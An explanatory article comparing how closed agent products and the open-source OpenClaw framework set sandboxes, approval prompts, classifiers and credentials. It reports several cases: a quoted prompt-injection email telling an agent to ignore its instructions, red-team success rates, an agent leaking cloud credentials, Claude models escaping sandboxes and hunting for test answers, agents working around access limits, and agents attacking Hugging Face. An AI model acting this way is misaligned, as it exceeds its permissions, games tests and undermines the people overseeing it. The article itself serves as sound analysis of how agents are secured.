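# Why frontier AI developers restrict agent autonomy while open-source releases do not

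## What is released when an AI agent is released?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, sell agents that by default work inside set limits and ask a person before taking risky steps. Other agents come from open-source projects. The best known is OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer. By default, it can run commands there without asking.

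Frontier developers' agents and open-source agents often use the same model. A person running OpenClaw, for example, may well be using Anthropic's Claude. An agent has several parts, which different people can control, and a developer can give one part away while keeping the others.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) breaks an agent down into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained system that reads and produces text. The harness, or agent framework, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Tools are the programs and services the agent can use, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a command line. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. Credentials and hosting are also worth separating when discussing control. Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens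 that let an agent act in somebody's accounts. Hosting refers to whose computers run the model, which are often not the ones that run the harness.

### One request, step by step

In Anthropic's example, an employee returns from a business trip and asks an agent to file the receipts. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) how Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent, handles a request. Other agents run on the same kind of loop, so his description also applies to the receipts request.

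The framework begins by assembling a prompt, the text the model will read. The employee's sentence is a small part of it. Codex CLI adds a description of every available tool, a list of the folders the agent may write to, instructions on when to ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in. It sends all this to the computers that host the model. If those belong to OpenAI, the server adds a system message, which carries more weight with the model than anything the framework or the user has written. Somebody who rewrites the entire framework still cannot change that message.

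The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as reading a photograph of a hotel bill. The request is only text, and the framework either opens the file, blocks the request, or first shows the user an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the action. After carrying out the call, the framework adds the result to the model's prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the employee may see one request and one answer with many steps in between.

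To submit the claim, the agent needs a credential for the expense system. Unless the employee has set up a separate account for the agent, the system records an ordinary login by the employee. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, warns that an OpenClaw agent also inherits the privileges that whoever installed it has on the computer. It can open any file that person can open, including the keys and tokens that OpenClaw stores, unless the user turns on a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, programs and networks an agent can reach.

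Suppose the expense system now flags the hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. In Anthropic's example, Claude might pause and ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy before trying again. Such a pause could occur because Anthropic trains its models to stop and ask in ambiguous situations, because the prompt includes an instruction to check first, or because the framework's code blocks further steps until somebody clicks a button. These safeguards are not equally dependable, though the user sees much the same thing in each case.

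In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until instructed. The inbox was so large that the framework had to compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version to stay within the amount of text the model can take in at once. By Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the instruction was lost during compaction and the agent began deleting mail. A rule that exists only in the prompt stops working if its text is removed, so IMDA advises users to enforce approvals through the surrounding system where they can.

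The loop also explains the best-known weakness of agents, prompt injection. Whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model may fail to keep the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In Anthropic's example, the attacker sends an email telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but concedes that these measures together do not guarantee protection.

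How much harm an injection does depends on the other parts of the agent. For example, an agent that cannot send mail cannot be made to forward it. A sandbox may not cover every tool the agent uses. Codex CLI's sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with it, and Bolin writes that tools from elsewhere, which users often add through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, must enforce their own limits. OpenClaw users extend their agents with "skills", which are files of instructions for particular tasks. Goldman (2026) points out in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the agent decides for itself when to use a skill and how to combine several.

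### Four powers a developer can keep or give up

A developer's control over an agent consists of the power to host it, set its limits, update it and withdraw it.

Hosting means running the model on computers the developer owns or rents, so every request passes through those computers. This allows Anthropic to monitor traffic for attacks, and any host to charge by use. The host also receives the user's data. IMDA cautions that OpenClaw may send a user's messages, files and emails to an outside model provider as context without the user's knowledge.

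The power to decide what an agent may do includes both choosing its defaults and restricting how users change them, which are easily confused. Every developer chooses defaults, the permissions that apply before the user changes anything, but only some can restrict changes. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can offer users a choice of settings that excludes dangerous ones. The author of an open framework also chooses defaults, but a user who dislikes them can edit the code.

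An update on a server reaches every user at once. With downloaded software, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. This difference matters a good deal for OpenClaw, which has needed many fixes. IMDA cites a count of more than 400 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities by late April 2026, over 100 of them high-severity. It also notes that the project's page listed more than 100 releases by then, with fixes for many of the problems. The project has kept up that pace, with OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) among the later releases, but a copy gets the fixes only if someone updates it.

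Withdrawal means ending access. Anthropic took a milder step on 4 April 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers use their Claude plans through OpenClaw and said it would extend the restriction to other outside frameworks. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid separately, which for some meant costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic explained in an email, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". OpenClaw's creator called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic banned nobody, but it could have ended access to Claude as quickly as it changed the price. It could not withdraw OpenClaw itself, because every installed copy still worked and could call another company's model.

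### What "open" describes

Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download, run and alter its trained parameters, the numbers produced by training, but may keep the training data and training code private. "Open" can therefore describe an agent's framework, its model, or both, and the four powers are divided differently in each case.

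| Arrangement | Who hosts | Who sets limits | Who updates | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed agent product (Codex web) | The company | The company; users choose among the settings it offers | The company | The company |
| Open framework calling a closed model (OpenClaw with Claude) | The company hosts the model, the user the framework | The company for the model, the user for the framework | The company for the model; the user decides whether to install new versions of the framework | The company can cut off the model; nobody can recall the framework |
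| Open framework running an open-weight model (OpenClaw with Nemotron) | The user | The user | The user decides whether to install new versions of either | Nobody, once the user has downloaded both |
| A closed company's openly licensed framework (Codex CLI with OpenAI's models) | The company hosts the model, the user the framework | The company for the model and for the framework's defaults, which the user can rewrite | The company for the model; the user decides whether to install new versions of the framework | The company can cut off the model; nobody can recall the framework |

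People probably misdescribe OpenClaw with Claude more often than any other arrangement. When the project announced its foundation, it promised an agent that "answers to you and you alone", in contrast to AI "locked in someone else's cloud". For users whose OpenClaw calls Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, which IMDA describes as the typical set-up, this is true only of the framework. The model still runs in someone else's cloud, and the April price change reached those users within a day.

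The promise is closer to true when the model is also open-weight. NVIDIA's NemoClaw package installs OpenClaw with the company's open Nemotron models and a security layer, so the whole agent can run on the user's own hardware. A user without suitable hardware can rent a server, which its owner can shut down, but the user can move the same weights elsewhere.

A company known for closed models can release an open framework, as OpenAI did with Codex CLI. When it came out in April 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *openai/codex* that it had the open-source Apache 2 licence, unlike Claude Code, Anthropic's competing product. The text that OpenAI supplies with the code confirms the licence, which permits commercial use and modification and disclaims liability, like the MIT licence that covers OpenClaw. OpenAI lists the command-line program, a development kit and a set of skills as open source, but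 lists Codex web and the extension for code editors as not open source. OpenAI's leading models, which all of these rely on, remain closed.

Codex CLI and OpenClaw with Claude are nearly alike in the table. The difference is that OpenAI develops the model and also sets the framework's defaults, so most people who install Codex CLI and leave the settings alone get the limits OpenAI chose. Users don't have to keep those limits, or even OpenAI's model. Bolin explains that they can direct the program to any server that follows the same technical format, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes it as able to work with any model. If a user edits a configuration file to point Codex CLI at an open-weight model running at home, their setup matches the third row of the table.

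### OpenClaw and who governs it

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. It was then called Warelay and did little more than relay WhatsApp messages. According to Willison, who traced the names through the project's records, it became CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Press accounts usually include only the last two changes. Steinberger switched to Moltbot because of trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, but he did not like the new name.

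Willison reported that by mid-February the project had 10,000 recorded code changes from 600 contributors and 196,000 "stars" on GitHub, the site where it publishes its code. Stars measure interest more than use. The project later put its growth at 4.5 million new agents a week, but that figure doesn't show how many are still running a month later. All Things Open's *OpenClaw*, a profile written for open-source programmers, attributes the appeal to everything around the model. OpenClaw gave existing models a memory, access to local files and a place in the chat apps people already used. An open framework need not be permissive. NanoClaw, one of the imitators that soon followed, isolates everything it runs by default.

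Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger*). The foundation took some months to acquire a staff. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew found volunteers trying to keep up with demand and undecided whether to keep the project experimental or build something companies could rely on.

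The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with full-time employees. OpenClaw says that the foundation exists to keep the software independent and under the MIT licence, and names the University of Michigan as its largest donor. Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* that the software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September 2026. OpenAI is also a major donor and has set up an internal team, led by Steinberger, to work on improvements shared with OpenClaw. The foundation says that Steinberger also "keeps making the calls" at OpenClaw, above all the technical ones. The licence supports the claim of independence to some extent, since anyone unhappy with those decisions may copy the code and develop it separately. For everyone who doesn't, the person with the most say over what OpenClaw permits by default is an employee of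 OpenAI, which sells its own closed agent product.

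## What do closed agent products restrict, and what do open frameworks leave to the user?

Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw all offer a sandbox and an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Closed and open agents therefore differ mainly in which limits apply by default and who can lift them.

Until August 2026, the leading closed agents generally asked a person before taking risky steps. According to OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation, Codex still did so by default. In Claude Code, a second AI model now gives most of the approvals.

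### The defaults in Codex and Claude

According to OpenAI's guide *Agent approvals & security*, what the Codex agent can do without approval depends on the folder where it starts. If the folder is under version control, which records changes so that programmers can undo them, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands there without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that uses the network. For folders without version control, Codex recommends a read-only setting that requires approval for every edit and command, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo.

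Codex can also use connected services such as mail. It always asks the user before making a call labeled "destructive", and it may ask before making one labeled as having side effects. This protection depends on the connection's developer labeling calls correctly.

Users can lift nearly all of these limits. They can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox, or turn off both with a single setting, which OpenAI advises against. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the limits as ones "you control". Employees may have less freedom, because administrators can impose requirements that users cannot override. OpenAI imposes such requirements on its own staff. In the set-up OpenAI (2026) described in May, employees cannot give Codex full access to their computers, and the agent needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites.

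At first, Claude Code could read files but had to ask before writing to one, running a command or using the network. Manual mode keeps much of this arrangement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August, and recent versions do so on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

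In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written to allow or forbid particular actions. It then lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks each action. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the proposed action but leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so text that an attacker has hidden in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly.

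Anthropic publishes the classifier's dozens of default rules. Under these rules, the classifier blocks sending sensitive data outside, deleting cloud storage data in bulk, changing live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks launching another agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox, which appears to cover OpenClaw on its default settings.

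A user can clear many of these blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. General permission to delete things is not enough. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

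Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier then blocks matching actions. But Claude Code does not store these instructions as rules, so compaction can erase them, just as it erased Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

Claude Code also has a mode that skips both the prompts and the classifier. Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. The first time somebody starts a session with it, they see a warning and a request to accept responsibility for what the agent does without checks. Claude Code still shows a prompt before running commands it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk, though a further setting removes that prompt too. Administrators can disable this mode, auto mode or both, and Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely.

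Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Its users are less likely to understand the commands in an approval prompt, so Cowork relies more on containment, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and can reach only a folder the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make the folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion, and an employer can limit which folders staff may share.

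The agent can still affect some things outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved locally installed tools out of it because many did not work well inside, so adding one is much like installing any other program. Connections to online services also extend what the agent can affect. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in "most Claude apps". It did not list the apps, so Cowork's users may now have a classifier as well.

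Claude Code can browse the web through Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. In auto mode, it can open an address the user named, a trusted internal site or a page on the user's own machine. The classifier blocks browser actions that could send a page's contents, cookies or login details to a different site.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can instruct the agent much more than they restrict what it can do. A normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent gets only a pairing code in reply. Group chats must be on an approved list, and members usually have to mention the agent by name. OpenClaw's *Security* describes these as "conservative defaults".

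OpenClaw applies few further checks to a message once it is approved. Its *Security trust model* gives the defaults for commands on the host computer as `security="full"`, which lets the agent run any command, and `ask="off"`, which lets it do so without asking anybody first. The project describes this as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". An agent with the messaging tool can also write to other conversations and other chat services unless the user restricts it.

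The project justifies this by assuming that each installation has a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other. If only the owner can give instructions, a prompt before every command makes them confirm what they just requested. The project says that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so people who don't trust each other need separate installations.

In May 2026, IMDA described OpenClaw's configuration of tools, skills and messaging channels as "permissive by default". For tools, this is compatible with the project's own description, since OpenClaw restricts who can access the agent but is permissive about what it can then do. The two accounts conflict on channels. IMDA warned that an agent in a shared channel, such as one on Slack, might take orders from any participant, but OpenClaw's November documentation describes approved lists for groups, with exceptions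 for a few workplace services. The project may have tightened its channel settings in between.

The trust model also determines which security reports OpenClaw acts on. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection that did not get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. It also closes reports that assume hostile people share one installation, and reports that agents on one installation can read each other's conversations, which they can by default.

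According to Steinberger's figures on the OpenClaw blog, the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 that reporters had marked critical, it closed 95. Many of the closures seem justified. Steinberger's examples include reports that the agent runs commands, or that someone who already has the password can do harm.

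These figures are weak evidence of whether the default is safe, however, because what counts as invalid depends partly on the default. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent delete its owner's files. Under the default, the agent needs no approval to delete files, so the attack would bypass no policy and probably would not count as a vulnerability, even though the owner lost the files.

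OpenClaw doesn't promise that the model will resist such an attack. It advises users to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then to think about the model. They should "assume the model can be manipulated; design so manipulation has limited blast radius". This is good advice, and Anthropic's engineers reason in much the same way about Cowork. But OpenClaw's default allows any command on the host, so users have to limit the damage themselves.

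### One task under three defaults

Suppose the owner of a small business keeps invoices in an ordinary folder on a laptop and tells an agent to "clear out old files and email the unpaid invoices". The owner has connected a mail account and accepted the recommended settings. The entries in the table below follow from the documented rules and leave out questions a model may ask when the rules don't require it.

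| Step | Codex | Claude Code in auto mode | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Owner not asked | Owner not asked inside the working folder; asked at the first read outside it | Owner not asked; the agent can read anything the owner can |
| Delete the old files | Owner asked | Owner not asked; the classifier probably blocks the deletion | Owner not asked |
| Email the unpaid invoices | Owner asked, if the mail connection declares that sending has side effects | Owner not asked, unless the mail tool or an employer requires it; the classifier reviews the message | Owner not asked |

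Codex asks before deleting the files because the folder has no version control. In a programmer's version-controlled folder, it could delete the same files without asking, just as OpenClaw would. It still couldn't change anything else on the laptop, and the programmer could restore any file that version control had recorded.

Claude Code's rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session applies to the deletion. The owner has authorised deletion in general but has not named any files, so Claude Code would probably still block it. Claude might then list the old files and ask which ones to delete. It might also move them to an archive folder, since the default rules allow ordinary file operations in the working folder.

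It is harder to predict whether the classifier would block the emails. It blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user has not authorised for that recipient. The owner seems to have asked Claude to send each customer their own invoice, but the classifier should stop Claude from attaching a spreadsheet of every customer's debts. In either case, the owner is relying on a model's judgement and might not hear about the emails until customers have them.

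Cowork's response depends on choices the owner made earlier. If the owner shared the folder without permission to delete, the deletion fails whatever the model does. If the owner never connected a mail account, Cowork cannot handle the emails.

OpenClaw's framework never prompts the owner to confirm the deletion. The owner may well get a question from the model anyway, because "old" is vague and developers train their models to check vague requests. But if the model goes ahead without checking, no other part of the system delays the deletion until the owner approves it.

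### How often people let agents proceed unasked

A default matters less if people change it or approve everything, and both are common. Anthropic reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considered many of those rules so broad that they effectively allowed any command. It also found that 62% of users had either tried the mode without checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

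In a quarter of those sessions, therefore, users chose to start with settings close to OpenClaw's default. That share may have fallen since Anthropic published the figures, because it announced auto mode as the new default at the same time, partly to give such users an alternative.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Their remedy, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox and has a second agent review requests to act outside it. Auto-review is optional in Codex, whereas Claude Code now uses its equivalent by default.

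Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in default mode. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

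People can approve most of a coding agent's requests without being careless, because most of those requests are harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Claude Code's users can also be critical, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

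The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce such a decline, but it isn't obvious that low stakes would.

Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. In Anthropic's data, they let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to watch the overall direction and step in when something looks wrong. This works only if someone is watching and can recognise a mistake, which is less likely when an agent works for hours or several run at once.

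By default, OpenClaw shows no approval prompts. Compared with a Claude Code user who clicks "yes" 97% of the time, an OpenClaw user gives up a check that often failed. Losing the sandbox or classifier matters more, because neither depends on the user's attention.

### What the model still refuses

Some limits remain even when every prompt is removed, because they are trained into the model. Bolin describes training as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to agent safety, with the framework's protections added to it. Trębacz and colleagues note that when a user gives Codex full access, the local software enforces no rules, but the model still has its training. Someone who runs Claude or GPT inside OpenClaw also gets the model's training and any checks the developer applies on its servers.

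How much protection this gives varies between models. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. With Claude Code's checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex in full-access mode, succeeded 19.03% of the time. The test did not include OpenClaw, but in an open framework that adds no limits of its own, attack success presumably varies this much depending on which model the user picks.

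Training helps much less when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that told Claude to carry out routine steps and also send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped it.

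### What a careful OpenClaw user has to add

OpenClaw offers many optional limits. A user can require approval for commands, restrict the agent to an approved list of commands, turn on a sandbox, or give each agent different permissions. The project publishes stricter preset configurations and a command that audits an installation. It cautions that approval prompts help keep the agent to what its owner intends but do not isolate hostile users from one another. Users can also run OpenAI's models through Codex inside OpenClaw, which adds Codex's controls, including automatic review of individual actions.

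IMDA's case study shows how much work OpenClaw leaves to the deployer. It draws on the experience of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. A careful deployer first installs OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud machine, away from sensitive data, under an account without administrator rights. IMDA prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one that can do everything. It also warns that a container, a common way of separating a program from the rest of a computer, may not isolate the agent enough because it shares the operating system's core.

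The agent then needs its own accounts. Ideally it never holds a real password. It sends requests with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real credential from a secure store. The deployer should also route outgoing traffic through a service that checks its destination, and keep the emergency stop, network rules and logs where the agent cannot alter them. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, so the deployer has to redirect them to keep a record of what the agent did.

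IMDA advises human approval before financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending external messages on an organisation's behalf. Given the small-business owner's request, an OpenClaw agent set up this way would ask before sending the invoices and before deleting any critical files. IMDA also advises deployers to test this by telling the agent to "clean up the folder", checking that it shows a preview and waits, and seeing what it does if the person says no.

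Read strictly, IMDA's advice means the owner should not give OpenClaw the invoices. IMDA advises against letting OpenClaw see financial information, and against using the open-source version in systems where errors could have serious consequences. IMDA acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, and asks people to accept the risk deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

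Cowork comes with several of these measures, such as the virtual machine, the restricted folder and the separate storage of passwords. An OpenClaw user has to know they are needed, then build and maintain them. A company with a security team can do this, but somebody who installed OpenClaw to tidy an inbox probably won't.

Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most corporate IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. The OpenClaw Foundation is trying to change this with OpenClaw Enterprise, a free, open-source platform that organisations run on their own infrastructure. It combines sandboxing, review by AI models and detailed permissions. OpenAI began the project and donated it to the foundation, which has developed it further with Red Hat and NVIDIA.

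OpenAI is also trying it out and, according to Lin, already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, responds to bug reports in the company's chat channels. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the announcement says that it can trace a bug, write a fix, publish it with video evidence and merge it into the code. The engineer does not say whether a person approves the merge. Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from merging a change that no human has approved.

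OpenAI describes adding safeguards beyond OpenClaw's default settings for agents with full access: Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, separate identities for agents, monitoring, and control services that it trusts. Other organisations can now install a similar platform, OpenClaw Enterprise, but Lin considers it suitable only for internal pilots so far. Version 1.0 is due by the end of 2026.

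## Why do companies say they restrict their agents, and what else do they gain?

Companies that restrict their agents usually give safety as the reason. The same restrictions can also save money, reassure cautious buyers and keep customers using one company's products. Anthropic has explained its safety reasoning in some detail in documents for engineers, customers and the US government.

### Likelihood and damage

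Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. They say better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. The possible damage has grown because people give more capable agents access to more things. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the engineers would have refused to give it a year earlier.

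Suppose an agent reads a thousand hostile emails, and better training cuts the share that fool it from 5% to 0.1%. Its owner can then expect one successful attack instead of fifty. One is still enough to expose the company's passwords if the agent can read them. An agent without access to the passwords cannot leak them, however many emails fool it.

The 0.1% figure is realistic, since Anthropic reports roughly that success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan. But real attackers can usually try again, and when the test allowed 100 attempts and let the attacker adapt between them, the rate rose to between 5% and 6%.

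Access limits also work without anyone predicting the cause of a failure. A password kept outside the sandbox is equally safe from a careless user, an attacker and a model that goes looking for it. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers expect more capable models to make fewer mistakes but find more ways around restrictions. The sandbox escapes show that access limits can also fail, because they depend on the software that enforces them.

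In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) made a similar argument to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that was collecting comments on agent security. Anthropic compared a successful prompt injection against a model in a tight sandbox with the same injection against a model that has broad file access and stored credentials. It wrote that the failure is identical in both cases but the consequences differ.

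Some of the paper's examples involve no attacker. In one, a user asks an agent to delete messages from the past month and from a particular sender. The user means only messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every message that fits either. In another, an agent without access to email sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters.

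Narrower permissions would have prevented some of this harm, but the salary example is a problem for Anthropic's approach. The agent read only documents it was allowed to read, so to prevent the harm, someone would have had to foresee what it could learn by combining them.

Anthropic acknowledged that much of this was precaution. Its list of threats came from its own research and testing rather than observed incidents, and it thought most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents. It expected that to change as companies gave agents more valuable access.

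Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it advises customers on prompt injection. *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that a more open environment gives attackers more places to hide instructions, and that more tools let attackers do more once an agent follows those instructions. Because Anthropic's own defences cannot guarantee protection, it asks customers to choose an agent's tools, data and permissions carefully.

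Anthropic also admits that nobody has a rigorous, standard way to compare how well different agents resist prompt injection. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, without independent verification, so customers have few ways to check a claim that a restricted agent is safer.

Anthropic does not want too many restrictions, because they can make agents less useful. It told the US government that if a person had to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. It prefers checks at the points where people pay attention. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, the user reviews and edits a plan for the whole task before the agent changes any files. Anthropic also relies on Claude to notice when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of its turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks.

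### Microsoft's draft code and the employee comparison

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. The code's single overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The code also prohibits models from trying to evade human oversight and from carrying out offensive cyber operations.

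Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. This puts control ahead of finishing the task, so an agent should leave a job undone if it can complete it only by getting around a restriction. Without such a rule, a model trained to complete tasks may treat the restriction as an obstacle to get past.

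Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because of an attack in July, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the attack "a warning shot". By September, however, Microsoft had been working on the code for five or six months. It must have started in the spring, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for the code.

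Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code, so the code offers little evidence so far of how the company's agents behave. The company asked for six weeks of public comment and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026. It will use that version to guide the models it develops from 2027.

A code like this governs what a model tries to do, but not what it can access. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer at the software company Ivanti, advises companies to treat an AI like a human employee who understands rules but not morals. Other experts told Axios that companies should restrict which tools and data their agents can use.

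Organisations already limit what trusted employees can do. A bank checks its cashiers' backgrounds and still limits how much each can pay out without a second signature. By the same reasoning, a company could trust a model's training and still withhold access the model doesn't need.

### Why scale makes a company cautious

A default on a hosted service applies to every customer who hasn't changed it. Suppose a default setting causes an agent to delete the wrong files once in 100,000 sessions. Somebody who starts ten sessions a day would expect to see this about once in 27 years and might reasonably accept the risk. A company that hosts five million sessions a day would have about fifty angry customers a day blaming it for the deleted files, and some might sue.

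OpenClaw's defaults also reach a great many people, but each owner installed free software on their own machine and bears their own losses. A bad default may therefore harm users as much in an open framework as in a hosted service while doing much less damage to the developer. A company also has more to lose when people associate it with an incident, as happened to OpenAI when the head of a rival AI business cited the Hugging Face attack to explain his own company's rules.

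Companies can limit this exposure by releasing a product to a few people first. Anthropic considers the open web an unusually hostile place for an agent, so it first gave Claude in Chrome to about a thousand subscribers on its Max plan. It used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering the product to all paying users.

Caution also helps companies sell their agents. Anthropic told the US government that large enterprises and regulated industries want security guarantees and control over their data before they trust agents with sensitive work, and that companies build these protections to meet the demand. It concluded that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security. Later in the same paper, it said that the incentives for people who connect agents to other services still reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both can be true, since a bank's security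 department and someone trying out a new assistant at home have different priorities.

For companies that sell agents, a restriction can be both a real protection and a selling point. OpenClaw's popularity gave them a chance to sell safer versions of the same idea. Axios reports that NVIDIA promoted NemoClaw as a way to make OpenClaw more reliable and secure, while the AI search company Perplexity pitched its own agent as a more secure alternative. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start Cowork tasks from a phone while the agent works on their computer. One admirer called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups".

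### The cost of agents that never stop

Commercial interests are easiest to see in Anthropic's decision to stop covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions in April 2026. A flat monthly price works when most subscribers use much less than the heaviest users. People who chat with a model have to stop to read, work and sleep, but an agent can run all night.

The Next Web reported that an OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's metered prices for developers. Anthropic's top subscription cost $200 a month. The website longform.social attributes the daily figures to developers' estimates and applies them to heavy use, so they probably describe extreme cases.

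Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* gives a more ordinary example. An analyst at the research firm, who used OpenClaw heavily for coding, reviewing documents and reorganising files, describes paying $25 to $50 a day after the change. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, roughly four to seven times the price of the $200 plan. Metered prices presumably include some profit, so Anthropic's own costs would be lower, but it was probably still losing money on many such customers.

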